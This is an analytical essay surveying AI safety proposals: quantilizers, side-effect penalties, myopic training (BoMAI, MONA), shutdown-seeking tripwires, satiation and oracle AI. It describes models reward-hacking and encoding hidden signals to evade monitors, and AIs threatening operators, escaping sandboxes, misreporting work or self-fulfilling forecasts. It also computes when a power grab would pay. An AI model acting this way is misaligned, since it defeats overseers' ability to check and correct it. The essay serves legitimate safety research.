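Suppose the trusted distribution contains 10,000 equally likely plans for filling the cauldron. One is a disaster but has the highest expected score, so a maximiser picks it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans, so the chance of disaster is 1 in 100. A human picking at random from the full list would run a risk of 1 in 10,000. Taylor proved that the same ratio limits average harm, so with q = 0.01 the expected harm is at most 100 times that of relying on the trusted distribution.

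*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The choice is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected the apples. If several plans tie at the cut-off, the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them according to their original weights, so a tie doesn't make an unusual plan as likely as a common one.

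Quantilizing also partly answers Armstrong's argument. Handing the job to a maximiser is a good way to satisfice, but a quantilizer will rarely do it if that action is very unlikely under the trusted distribution.

The guarantee weakens when the agent makes many choices. Suppose a disaster requires three steps in a row, and the agent quantilizes separately at each step with q = 0.01. Each step can become 100 times likelier, so the whole sequence can become a million times likelier. The designer could avoid this by sampling complete plans, but that takes much more computation. MIRI reports that Taylor's ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and also when typical actions in the trusted distribution tend to have very high or very low expected scores.

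The bound also applies to success. If a human would find a proof in one attempt out of a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will find it in at most one attempt out of ten million. To make the proof likely, the designer has to set q near one in a billion, and then the guarantee also allows disasters to become a billion times more likely. A quantilizer can safely improve on what people already do fairly often, but it isn't much help with a problem that no mathematician has been able to solve.

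Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee holds. He divides what the designer wants into an explicit reward, which the agent can see, and an implicit reward, which it can't. Suppose the implicit part can only take points away, and human demonstrations lose at most k points on it on average. A quantilizer's expected total reward is then at least its expected explicit reward minus k/q. With k = 0.001 and q = 0.01, the expected loss is at most 0.1, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. The guarantee fails if the implicit part can also add unlimited points, because a few very good demonstrations could then offset some terrible ones in the average, and the quantilizer might copy the terrible ones.

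Carey also tested the idea in three simulated environments where the explicit reward was misleading. In one, a car had to get over a hill but earned reward for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged hopper earned reward for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game where a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three, and the quantilizers did better.

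The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation in the hopper environment, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including Pinball, the only environment where the theory gave a guarantee. The Pinball result doesn't contradict the theorem, because Carey's quantilizers learned from a limited set of recorded attempts and only approximated the right distribution, but any real system would have the same difficulty.

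The trusted distribution is harder to obtain than the theorem suggests. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where one would come from. Recorded human behaviour is a reasonable source for pinball, but for work that no human has done, the designer would have to trust another system's guesses about what a sensible person might do.

### Charging for side effects and computing power

A designer can also leave the agent as a maximiser and put a price on drastic plans. Attainable utility preservation, the method in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), charges the agent for changing what it could achieve. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula in this form:

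adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty / scale

penalty = sum over i of |Qi(s, a) − Qi(s, a0)|

scale = sum over i of Qi(s, a0)

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, and a0 is a baseline action, usually doing nothing. The designer picks some auxiliary goals that have little to do with the task. Qi(s, a) is how well the agent could do on auxiliary goal i from then on if it took action a in state s. λ sets the weight of the penalty, and the scale keeps the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary goals.

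Here is the broom's choice again, with two auxiliary goals, invented values and λ = 0.1:

| Plan | Chance of a full cauldron | Attainable on goal 1 | Attainable on goal 2 | Penalty / scale | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry buckets | 0.999 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 0.02 | 0.997 |
| Enchant a thousand brooms | 0.9999 | 9 | 8 | 0.70 | 0.930 |

With the penalty, the broom carries buckets instead of enchanting helpers. A thousand helpers would be useful for almost anything, so enchanting them would change what the broom could achieve on both auxiliary goals, and the penalty for that would be far larger than the 0.0009 it would gain. This comes close to penalizing power directly, in Turner and colleagues' sense. The penalty counts losses as well as gains, which helps avoid giving the agent a reason to protect particular abilities.

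Overman and Bayati list three limitations. The designer has to calculate how well the agent could do on every auxiliary goal, has no principled way to choose λ, and gets no guarantee about how often the agent will still do something unacceptable.

The choice of λ matters more than the broom example suggests. The broom carries buckets at any value between about 0.0013 and 50, and does nothing above 50. The AI with the hard theorem could raise its chance of a proof from 1% to 25% by trying to seize computers. If that attempt carried the same penalty as the thousand brooms, and ordinary work the same penalty as the buckets, λ would have to be above about 0.35 to deter the attempt. The value of 0.1 that worked for the cauldron would be too low, so a penalty tuned on easy jobs could fail on a hard one.

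The formula also measures only what this one agent could achieve. If the broom built a machine to do the drastic work but did not control it, the broom's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals might hardly change. The penalty would then be small even though the effect on the workshop was enormous.

Overman and Bayati's own method replaces the calculated values with scores from a group of overseers and raises λ after each observed failure. This controls the long-run rate of failures, but it is less suitable where a single failure would be disastrous, because λ rises only after a failure has happened.

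Another kind of penalty applies to thinking. *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, a forum post, describes an AI asked for a plan to collect 10,080 paperclips. A separate program predicts how likely each plan is to work, and the AI's goal is to find one with a 90% chance of success as quickly as it can. Further effort to raise the chance to 99.99% would only count against it. So the AI has a reason to use no more intelligence than the job needs, and elaborate schemes involving nanotechnology would usually take too long to design.

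The post's author worries most that the AI might output a slightly modified copy of its own code without the time limit. Writing the copy would take little thought, and the copy could then think indefinitely. The author notes that the plan would also have to include getting a computer to run the copy and making the copy care about paperclips, and that people might keep the AI from seeing its own code. These obstacles might be enough to stop a weak system. Readers also objected that a plan can be quick to find and still be unsafe, and that the predicting program might itself try to get more computers.

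### Ending the agent's concern with the episode

Gaining power helps an AI only if the power arrives while the AI still cares about the outcome. A myopic AI gives no weight to anything after the current episode or answer, so there is much less time in which power could help it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) worked out such a design, called boxed myopic artificial intelligence (BoMAI), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*.

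BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gives a reward of 0. Otherwise, the episode ends at a time limit. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise the reward for the current episode.

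The system can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, and by then it has received all the rewards it cares about. Seizing a computing cluster next week would add nothing to a score that was final this afternoon. Instrumental pressure is V(with r) minus V(without r), which is zero for any resource r outside the room. Cohen and colleagues argue that this would hold even for an omniscient system that knew how to take over.

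But the system also has to believe that outside power is useless to it. BoMAI learns its model of the world from experience, and if nobody has ever tampered with the computer's memory, two models could fit that experience equally well. In one, its reward is whatever the operator gives, and in the other, it is whatever number the computer has stored. Under the second model, BoMAI might gain by persuading the operator to go out and start some process that later changes the number, which would make outside power useful again.

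Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising memory. A model in which outside events can change the current episode's reward has to track the outside world while the episode runs. Other models can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens, which takes less memory. BoMAI therefore gives less initial credence to models that need more memory during an episode, multiplying the credence by a number β, less than 1, for each extra unit of memory.

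Their safety theorem has two main assumptions: the true world is among the models BoMAI considers, and any sufficiently accurate model that gives it a reason to interfere with the outside world needs more memory than the true one. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer. If all this holds, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on models that give it no such reason approaches 1 as β approaches 0. They also prove that BoMAI will eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes, but less often as it learns.

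"Eventually" could be a long time. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that BoMAI would learn that opening the door ends its reward well before it knew enough about the outside world to form elaborate plans. The design is also impossible to run, because BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. Their evidence for the memory assumption is slight. They cite a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, where the better programs for larger environments used more memory.

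The theorem is still instructive because it doesn't depend on the subject of the work. Cohen and colleagues expect that BoMAI could propose groundbreaking cancer research, and the argument applies to that as well as it does to number theory. An agent that cared about every theorem it would ever prove would have a reason to gather computers between problems, even if it only ever did mathematics. How useful power is to an agent depends directly on the length of time it cares about, rather than on the subject it works on.

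Myopia does not remove every danger inside the room. The operator rewards answers that seem convincing, so being right helps BoMAI only as far as the operator can tell. BoMAI also loses the rest of its reward if the operator opens the door, so it might play down a medical emergency to keep the operator there. It could also threaten to cause damage outside unless it got a high reward. Cohen and colleagues don't think this is extremely dangerous, since BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. That is a fair answer if the operator remains clear-headed, but a long conversation with a very capable persuader might make this harder.

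### Google DeepMind's experiments with short-sighted training

Ordinary reinforcement learning discourages myopia because it gives an action credit for the rewards that come after it. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a way to limit that credit. They wanted to prevent a system from reward hacking, or scoring well by means its designers did not intend, through several steps that work only in combination.

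MONA trains the system on each step separately:

reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what the step led to. The system can still learn to make long-term plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under this rule the system has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not later ones. So it might still try to mislead the overseer about the current step.

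Researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In two of them, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, performed two-step tasks.

In the programming task, the model first wrote tests for some code and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for correct tests, even if they covered very little. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by poor code that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA-trained model received less measured reward but wrote better code. These results may slightly overstate how well both methods work, because Farquhar and colleagues first prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

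The loan task involved hiding information. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

Ordinary training produced a model that never mentioned nationality but signalled it through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's finances with suspicion, and then rejected the English applicant. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA-trained model's performance didn't change, and it scored about as well as possible without using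 nationality.

One experiment studied longer plans in a small grid world. An agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected this. A far-sighted agent learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. Lengthening the agent's horizon made the cheat more common. It also improved performance when the overseer's approval was unreliable, so a designer with a poor overseer would have some reason to risk a longer horizon.

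The benefit is easily lost, as one variation on the loan task shows. Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used the result as the approval, instead of asking an overseer for a forecast. The trained model soon learned to send hidden signals about nationality to the frozen copy. Approval has to depend on whether a step looks good beforehand, because basing it on the actual outcome, though it sounds more rigorous, brings back the reward hacking.

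These results are encouraging, although the language tasks had only two steps and Farquhar and colleagues built all three settings to show the problem. MONA also doesn't stop a hack that fits into one step, such as code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. It can also lower performance, because the overseer won't approve strong moves that look like mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a system trained this way would find anything like move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. Similarly, a theorem prover whose overseer had to approve each idea in advance might miss some very good proofs.

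### Can developers train these limits into a system?

A system may not learn the goal its developers meant to reward, as the CoinRun agent showed, and capping the reward does little to help. A theorem prover's reward is already capped at 1, like the broom's score, but training still pushes the chance of success as high as it can.

Developers could approximate a quantilizer without changing what the model has learned by having it write several hundred answers, scoring them all and using one picked at random from the top 1%. This is practical for short answers, but for a job that takes a day, they would need hundreds of complete attempts for each one they used. They would also be trusting the model's own distribution of answers. If it already contained many dangerous plans, the selected answers could contain an even higher proportion of them without violating the quantilizer's bound. Penalties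 on side effects are further from practical use, because they require good estimates of what a general-purpose model could achieve on other goals after each of its actions.

Short-sighted training is the easiest of these limits to apply, since developers decide how far back a reward reinforces earlier actions, and the MONA experiments applied it to a real language model. But it removes only the incentive that this stage of training would have created. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if developers succeed in giving a model a character, the model may pursue reward hacks that the training never encouraged. A model that picked up a lasting goal from earlier training could likewise keep it through any number of short episodes.

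Developers may also not want to limit their systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, rejects a general limit on how hard a system optimises because it would reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard. It is more favourable to short planning horizons and cites MONA as an example. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that competition will keep companies from making lazy AIs, and developers have since trained models to keep working on a task for days.

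Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they thought were too weak and too limited in their uses to make it worthwhile. They recommended closer monitoring for reward hacking first. They expected this advice to change as models became more capable, especially once models seemed able to copy themselves, and thought MONA might then be necessary, though not sufficient.

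## Could an endless harmless task keep a dangerous AI occupied?

Designers use limited tasks and short episodes to stop an AI from trying too hard. An absorbing task lets it try as hard as it likes, but at something harmless. People who propose one accept that the AI's goals may be wrong, and hope that it will want the harmless thing more than power, or find it easier to get than power. Whether this works depends on whether the AI can ever have enough of the harmless thing, and on whether acting in the physical world could get it more of it.

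### Endless tasks

Calculating the digits of pi is the usual example of a harmless task that never ends. An AI that wants as many digits as possible will still stop calculating for a while if that lets it calculate more digits later, so the task may not keep it too busy to cause trouble.

Suppose it calculates at a steady rate, and each year there is a 1% chance that someone switches it off for good. Then:

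expected digits = digits per year / yearly chance of shutdown

An AI that computes digits of pi and has a 1% chance each year of being switched off can expect to produce about 100 more years' worth of digits. If it paused for a year to make itself harder to switch off, and cut the risk to 0.1%, it could expect about 1,000 years' worth, a gain of 900 for the one year lost. Doubling its hardware would also double the total, and more speed or security would always help. Russell makes the same point about pi in the coffee passage that Conitzer quotes.

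An AI that cared only about today's digits wouldn't stop calculating for a year to get more hardware, but then its short horizon would be protecting people and the endless task would add nothing. Even if the scheme worked, the owners would have paid for a powerful AI and received only digits of pi that nobody needs. They could assign useful mathematics instead, but the AI would have the same reasons to want hardware and security.

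### Goals inside a toy world

The AI in the example wants computers because its goal is to have the digits of pi calculated and stored, which is a physical event. The digits themselves are already fixed and computers can't change them, so an AI whose goal concerned only abstract objects would not have this reason to want computers.

One proposal uses this to get useful work from an AI. Designers specify a small world with physics much like ours. It contains an AI that runs on idealised hardware and tries to give the rest of that world some property, such as having a strong, light bridge in it. People then simulate this world, watch what the AI builds and copy it.

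Suppose this AI considers tricking its observers into giving it more computing power. The trick might help the physical computer interfere with the simulation people are running. But the toy world defined by the mathematical specification contains no observers or spare computers, so the trick would change nothing there. By the AI's own standard the trick is wasted effort, so an accurate simulation of the AI wouldn't attempt it. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* makes the general point that an agent can maximise a utility function (a score for how good each outcome is) without seizing the world, because the function need not be about material resources.

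The argument works for an AI with exactly that goal, but training one would be hard. The training signal comes from a physical computer running the simulation, so the AI might learn to care about the score stored there instead of the abstract world. The same ambiguity arose with BoMAI, the boxed AI that Cohen and colleagues designed.

A toy-world AI could at least do some work, since plenty of engineering needs only physics that people already know how to simulate. But it would lack an engineer's common sense. Engineers respect many constraints that they would struggle to write down, and these apply in the toy world only if somebody adds them. The AI's best bridge might depend on a quirk of the simulation or be impossible to maintain.

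### When a fixed prize beats a gamble on power

An AI with goals in the physical world might still leave people alone if it can get enough of what it wants. Suppose it wants a high score from the program that grades its work. Let a perfect score be worth 1 to it, and let 0 be what it gets if people catch it misbehaving. Its developers promise a prize worth s, and it believes they will pay with probability c. A bid for power succeeds with probability q and would let it set its own score. It may also want something that only power can bring, worth A on the same scale. The bid pays when:

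q > (c × s) / (1 + A)

When A is 0, this is the condition that Redwood Research gives for an AI whose unwanted preferences are all cheap to satisfy. Some invented values show how much each part matters:

| Case | s | c | A | A bid pays if its chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid only for success at a task it will probably fail | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Guaranteed prize | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.89 |
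| Guaranteed prize, little trust in the developers | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Guaranteed prize, slight ambition | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Guaranteed prize, strong ambition | 0.99 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.09 |

An AI with a 50% chance of successfully seizing power would try in the first case but not in the second. The difference is due to the prize, which the AI receives whether or not it solves the problem. A hard task therefore no longer gives it more reason to seize power than an easy one, but the prize also gives it no incentive to solve the problem.

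The table also shows when an AI would take its prize by force. Even an AI with no ambition would do better to seize the grading program than to trust the developers if it were 95% sure of winning and considered them 90% reliable.

*Can the AI be satisfied*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives further reasons why a contented AI might not stay contented. An AI with some wants that can be satisfied and one that can't would still always want more, just as a diver with enough air stops worrying about oxygen but still wants other things. Even a superintelligence that wanted only to paint one particular car red could keep checking that the car was red and building defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue.

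This shows that such an AI would have a use for more resources, but not that it would run a serious risk to get them. In the table, a slight ambition lowers the threshold only from 0.89 to 0.80. A fixed prize might therefore restrain an AI that could easily fail. The objection is much stronger when q is close to 1, as it would be for the superintelligence the book is about, and a fixed prize would do little to restrain that kind of AI.

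### Decoys that a misbehaving AI would reach first

A designer can also make an AI's largest possible reward so hard to reach that the AI gets it only once it has become worryingly capable. One version uses a hash function, which turns any text into a scrambled number. The AI does its normal job but can occasionally ask for a puzzle: find a text whose hash begins with M zeros. If it succeeds, it can get that reward either by solving such puzzles forever or by turning itself off.

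A good hash function has no known shortcut, so searching for M binary zeros takes about 2^M attempts. Forty zeros take roughly a trillion attempts, and each extra zero doubles the work. The designer can therefore set the difficulty quite precisely, making the task harder than the AI's normal job but easier than breaking out and spreading across the internet.

Hash puzzles test computing power, so a persuasive AI with few chips would fail them. It could then talk somebody into lending it more chips, which is the behaviour the decoy should prevent. Offering many kinds of decoy would help, if the designer could think of one for each dangerous skill. Puzzles that give rewards for ever also have the same problem as pi, because the AI would have a stream of rewards to protect.

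In the *Half baked AI safety ideas thread*, a contributor suggests putting a badly secured computer beside a stamp-collecting AI and having it record the AI's reward. An AI clever enough to hack the computer could set its reward to infinity and change its clock so that infinite time seemed to have passed. It would then have nothing left to gain, so it would do nothing. But this works only if the AI wants the number on the computer. An AI that had learned in training to want stamps would have no reason to change the number. The contributor also warns about AIs that seek long-term reward.

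### Shutdown as the prize

If an AI's reward is being switched off, it won't be around to guard that reward after getting it. *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* names this idea after a character in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* whose ultimate goal is to cease to exist, and who treats the jobs people give him as secondary.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found that a small change in the rewards can make an agent seek its own death. They studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that no real computer could run, and a variant that already knows how its environment works. In their model, a dead agent observes nothing more, and death has the same value as receiving zero reward for ever. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.6 at each of its next ten steps. Living is worth 6 and dying is worth 0, so it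 avoids death. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, living is worth −4 and dying is still worth 0, so it seeks death. They proved that the variant that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative, and chooses certain death whenever it can if rewards are always negative.

"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" suggests using a shutdown-seeking AI as a tripwire, since an AI that became competent enough to destroy itself would do so before it could improve itself into a superintelligence. But the paper also shows that AIXI can never observe its own death, so each time it survives a risk it becomes more confident that the risk wasn't real. A shutdown-seeking AI that reasoned this way might conclude after several failed attempts that it can't shut itself down. It would then return to its job, which would make the tripwire less reliable.

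Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, turned the idea into a design. The AI's only final goal is to be shut down, but its environment prevents this until the AI either does enough useful work or develops a dangerous ability. To guard against hacking, for example, people could keep the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock. The AI would have to earn access by working unless it became able to hack, in which case it would open the safe and shut itself down.

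Goldstein and Robinson argue that giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down avoids the endless double-checking that made Mickey's broom dangerous. An AI that is still thinking knows that it hasn't shut down, and once it has shut down it can't check anything. The AI might still disempower people beforehand to make sure that its one attempt succeeds. They reply that people might block such a plan, so a simple attempt at shutdown would be more reliable.

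Conitzer keeps a useful task as a secondary goal and places the AI inside two nested sandboxes, or sealed computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, with an off-switch just outside it. The outer one is as strong as possible. Any dangerous skill should offer a quick way out of the inner sandbox. For example, developers might set up a public website and tell the AI that a single visit from anyone will release it. An AI able to manipulate people could surely get someone to visit the site, and would then have no need to manipulate anyone into doing something worse.

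Conitzer sets out conditions under which this would work. For every dangerous level of capability:

1. Some lower level is already enough to get out of the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test an AI between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
3. That AI immediately gets out and presses the button.
4. Developers then stop building stronger AIs.

If all these assumptions hold, nobody ever builds the dangerous AI, because a weaker one will have shut itself down and its developers will have stopped. Conitzer accepts that they are strong and uses them to show what could go wrong. The first requires developers to anticipate every dangerous skill, and the second rules out sudden large jumps in ability. The fourth may be the hardest to meet. An AI that keeps switching itself off earns its owners nothing, so they would be tempted to make the button a little harder to reach each time.

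The third condition depends on training. Goldstein and Robinson suggest rewarding an AI whenever it presses a shutdown button, but it might learn to value pressing the button and disconnect it from the power supply so that it could keep pressing. It might also learn to want as many shutdowns as possible, which would give it a reason to have itself switched back on. If it regarded every copy of itself as part of itself, it might try to destroy them all, along with much else. Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026) proposes checking the goal by giving the AI a chance to shut down and seeing whether it does. The test is sensible, but a general-purpose model could pass it by learning to press buttons in test rooms, without wanting to shut down anywhere else.

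Threats are a worse problem with a shutdown-seeking AI than with most others, because it wants to be switched off. An AI that wants money for a staple factory and threatens to blow up a building risks being switched off, which would ruin its plans. A shutdown-seeking AI doesn't face that risk, and if its task is hard, frightening people into switching it off could be far easier than finishing the work. Goldstein and Robinson propose responding to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, in which people cut the AI's computing power until it can barely run but leave it on. This might deter threats if people could stay calm enough to do it while the AI was carrying one out. The problem also counts against Conitzer's more modest hope that adding a shutdown goal to other safety measures might never make things worse.

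A shutdown-seeking AI could be useful because people choose its secondary task. It might waste time looking for a way to shut itself down, although Conitzer expects that a sensible AI would soon give up and work on the task. A greater worry is that an AI might work well for years, until people depend on it, and then find the shutdown button. Conitzer therefore recommends puzzles that an AI will either solve at once or never solve.

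### Satisfying the wants an AI already has

Decoys and off-switches require developers to give an AI a new desire. Redwood Research starts instead from unwanted desires that training has already produced and that are easy to satisfy. It compares them to hunger. Most people would steal food if they had no other way to eat, so societies try to ensure that people can get food without stealing.

Wanting a high score is the main candidate for a motive that an endless harmless task could satisfy. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems routinely write the expected test answers into their code, train on the test set and play down problems in their work. This behaviour is still somewhat incoherent, but it increasingly looks as if it comes from a desire to do well in training and evaluations.

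To find the right payment, developers would offer the AI a choice on a real task: either a guaranteed payment plus a small bonus for good work, or a 99% chance of whatever easily provided thing it wanted most. They would adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI was roughly indifferent, then pay that amount for as long as they didn't catch it undermining their control. This is how they would set s in the table. The method fails for a want that spans many tasks, such as having its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) stored permanently, because developers can't honestly offer that in one experiment and withhold it in the next.

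The post's author tried a rough version on Claude Opus 4.6, offering it a choice between a $50 charitable donation, with $5 more for good work, and a 90% chance of something else. In one run Claude reluctantly took the donation, and in the other it declined to choose. It generally denied having preferences of its own. Two runs can't show whether that was true, and a model might deny wanting high scores because it expects its developers to disapprove.

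Developers could avoid some of this guesswork by choosing an easily satisfied desire for the model themselves. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposed training a model so that any urge to cheat would come from a harmless wish to score well on the current task. *Early stage empirical work on spillway motivations*, posted a few days later, describes first experiments in which researchers trained a model on artificial documents about PRISM-4, a persona with this wish. Once the model was in use, they would satisfy the wish by telling the model that its score is 1 whatever it does, hoping that only its wish to help would then guide its actions.

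This works only if the model has learned to want a high score for its own sake. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that models can produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons, citing the CoinRun agent. A model that wants a high score today looks much like one that wants high scores as a route to long-term influence, but telling the second model that its score is 1 wouldn't satisfy it.

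Satisfying a mixed AI's easily satisfied wants can even make it more dangerous. Once the AI with slight ambition in the table has its prize, it can gain only progress towards its ambition by subverting its developers. It still has about 0.89 to lose if they catch it, which should deter an open bid for power. But if they would catch an act of sabotage only once in a hundred times, the AI loses less than 0.01 on average by attempting it, so it comes out ahead even if the act brings only a tenth of the ambition's value.

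Satiation could improve or harm a model's useful work. A model that already has its reward might give up when its code repeatedly fails the tests. Developers could train it to keep trying, but that training might make it dissatisfied with its reward again. On work that people can't easily check, such as AI safety research, a satisfied model would have less reason to fake a good result. Redwood Research thinks satiation is most likely to be worthwhile for this kind of work, with early systems that can't yet take over.

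## Is an AI that only answers questions safe?

*Thinking inside the box* examines oracle AIs, which can act on the world only by answering questions, while a satisfied AI may still have many ways to act. An oracle AI doesn't place orders, write to strangers or run machines, and people decide what to do with each answer.

A superintelligent system would have great power to steer the future towards its goals, so restricting its actions would help even if those goals were flawed. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, calls oracles, which only answer questions, "strictly safer" than general AIs. An unrestricted AI can send any message an oracle can, and it can do other things as well. Armstrong also thinks people could add many further layers of precaution.

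This comparison assumes that people would treat an oracle's messages the same way as an unrestricted AI's. They might check an unrestricted AI's work carefully but follow an oracle's advice without much thought. Armstrong himself warns that people could come to depend on an oracle and would still be vulnerable to traps and social engineering.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume that the box around the oracle is perfect, so it can affect the world only through its answers. A capable oracle that wanted to get out could still pretend to be kind, offer bribes, make threats, or give an answer whose side effects eventually led to its release. They mention informal role-plays in which the person playing the oracle talked a supervisor into letting it out surprisingly often. Role-plays between volunteers are weak evidence about superintelligent systems, but they suggest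 that a supervisor's determination is a poor safeguard.

An oracle doesn't have to deceive anyone to change the world. It can do so with a forecast that comes true.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A scoring rule gives a forecast a score once people know the outcome. The rule is proper if a forecaster can't expect to do better than by reporting its real beliefs, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. One example is the quadratic rule. If p is the forecast probability of an event, then:

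score if it happens = 2p − p² − (1 − p)²

score if it doesn't = 2(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)²

A forecaster whose probability p is correct can expect a score of p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.5 for a toss-up and close to 1 for a near certainty.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, apply the rule to a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money, so the forecast is performative, meaning that it affects what it predicts. In their example, a published forecast of p makes the real probability of a run:

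f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

| Published forecast of a run | Real chance once people have read it | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | about 95% | 0.89 |

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. An oracle that maximizes its expected score will not pick 60%, because the outcome would then be hard to predict. Publishing 90% instead raises its expected score by 0.30 and makes a run much more likely. The oracle has no preference for a run, since a forecast of 10% would score just as well. But it can score higher than with either forecast by announcing that a run is certain, which is false but would make a run almost certain.

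The problem also arises outside banking and with scoring rules other than the quadratic one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule (one that makes honesty the only best policy when forecasts have no influence), there are situations with a single accurate forecast where an inaccurate one scores higher. They also ran 948 simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated influence. On average, the straight-line distance between the highest-scoring forecast's probabilities and the true ones was 0.10. Because the simulated worlds were invented, this figure is weak evidence of how large the error would be in real forecasting.

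A good track record wouldn't show whether an oracle was steering events. If it always announced a 90% chance of a run for banks like this one, about 90% of them would suffer runs, and its record would look excellent. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives simple examples of forecasts that match the outcomes perfectly on average but explain none of the variation among them.

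It is less clear that a trained oracle would choose its forecasts this way. Training on historical questions doesn't reward influence, because forecasts can't affect events that have already happened. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) suggests several ways it could happen anyway. The system might search through possible forecasts and compare their expected scores. Competition might favour the models with the best records, including models that got them by influencing events. Or a model might learn from historical questions to aim for accuracy, and keep that aim once it understood that its forecasts could influence events.

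### Easier questions and more computers

An oracle that maximizes its total score over many questions has reason to influence which questions it is asked, as well as the outcome of the current one. Suppose it will answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions under the quadratic rule. Its expected total is 500 points if all of them are toss-ups, and about 980 if it can answer every one with 99% confidence. Remarks that led its users towards easier questions could therefore raise its expected total by up to 480 points.

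More computing power could have a similar effect. If it raised the oracle's justified confidence on a typical question from 70% to 90%, the expected score would rise from 0.58 to 0.82, or by 240 points over the 1,000 questions. Although the oracle can't buy computers itself, it can advise people to do so. The advice might be sound, which would make the motive hard to detect.

Making the oracle care only about the current episode removes these incentives, as it did for the boxed AI that Cohen and colleagues designed. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a forum post, describes such myopia as quite likely to be necessary. But myopia doesn't protect the bank, because the run improves the oracle's score on that one forecast. It also offers less protection when the outcome takes a long time to arrive. If the oracle receives its score a year after making a forecast, events outside the box matter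 to it for that whole year.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle earns rewards only when its answer has no readers. It works as follows:

1. People ask about a quantity F that an automatic system can measure later, such as a share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives its answer, o.
3. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer.
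4. Usually there is no erasure. The oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. The automatic system waits, measures F and scores the answer.

The reward is:

R = I × S(F, o)

I is 1 if the system erases the answer and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle does best by reporting what it expects F to be if nobody reads the answer. Its answer can't change F in that case, so it gains nothing by making a forecast come true.

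Suppose the system erases 1% of answers, and the bank has a 20% chance of a run if no forecast appears:

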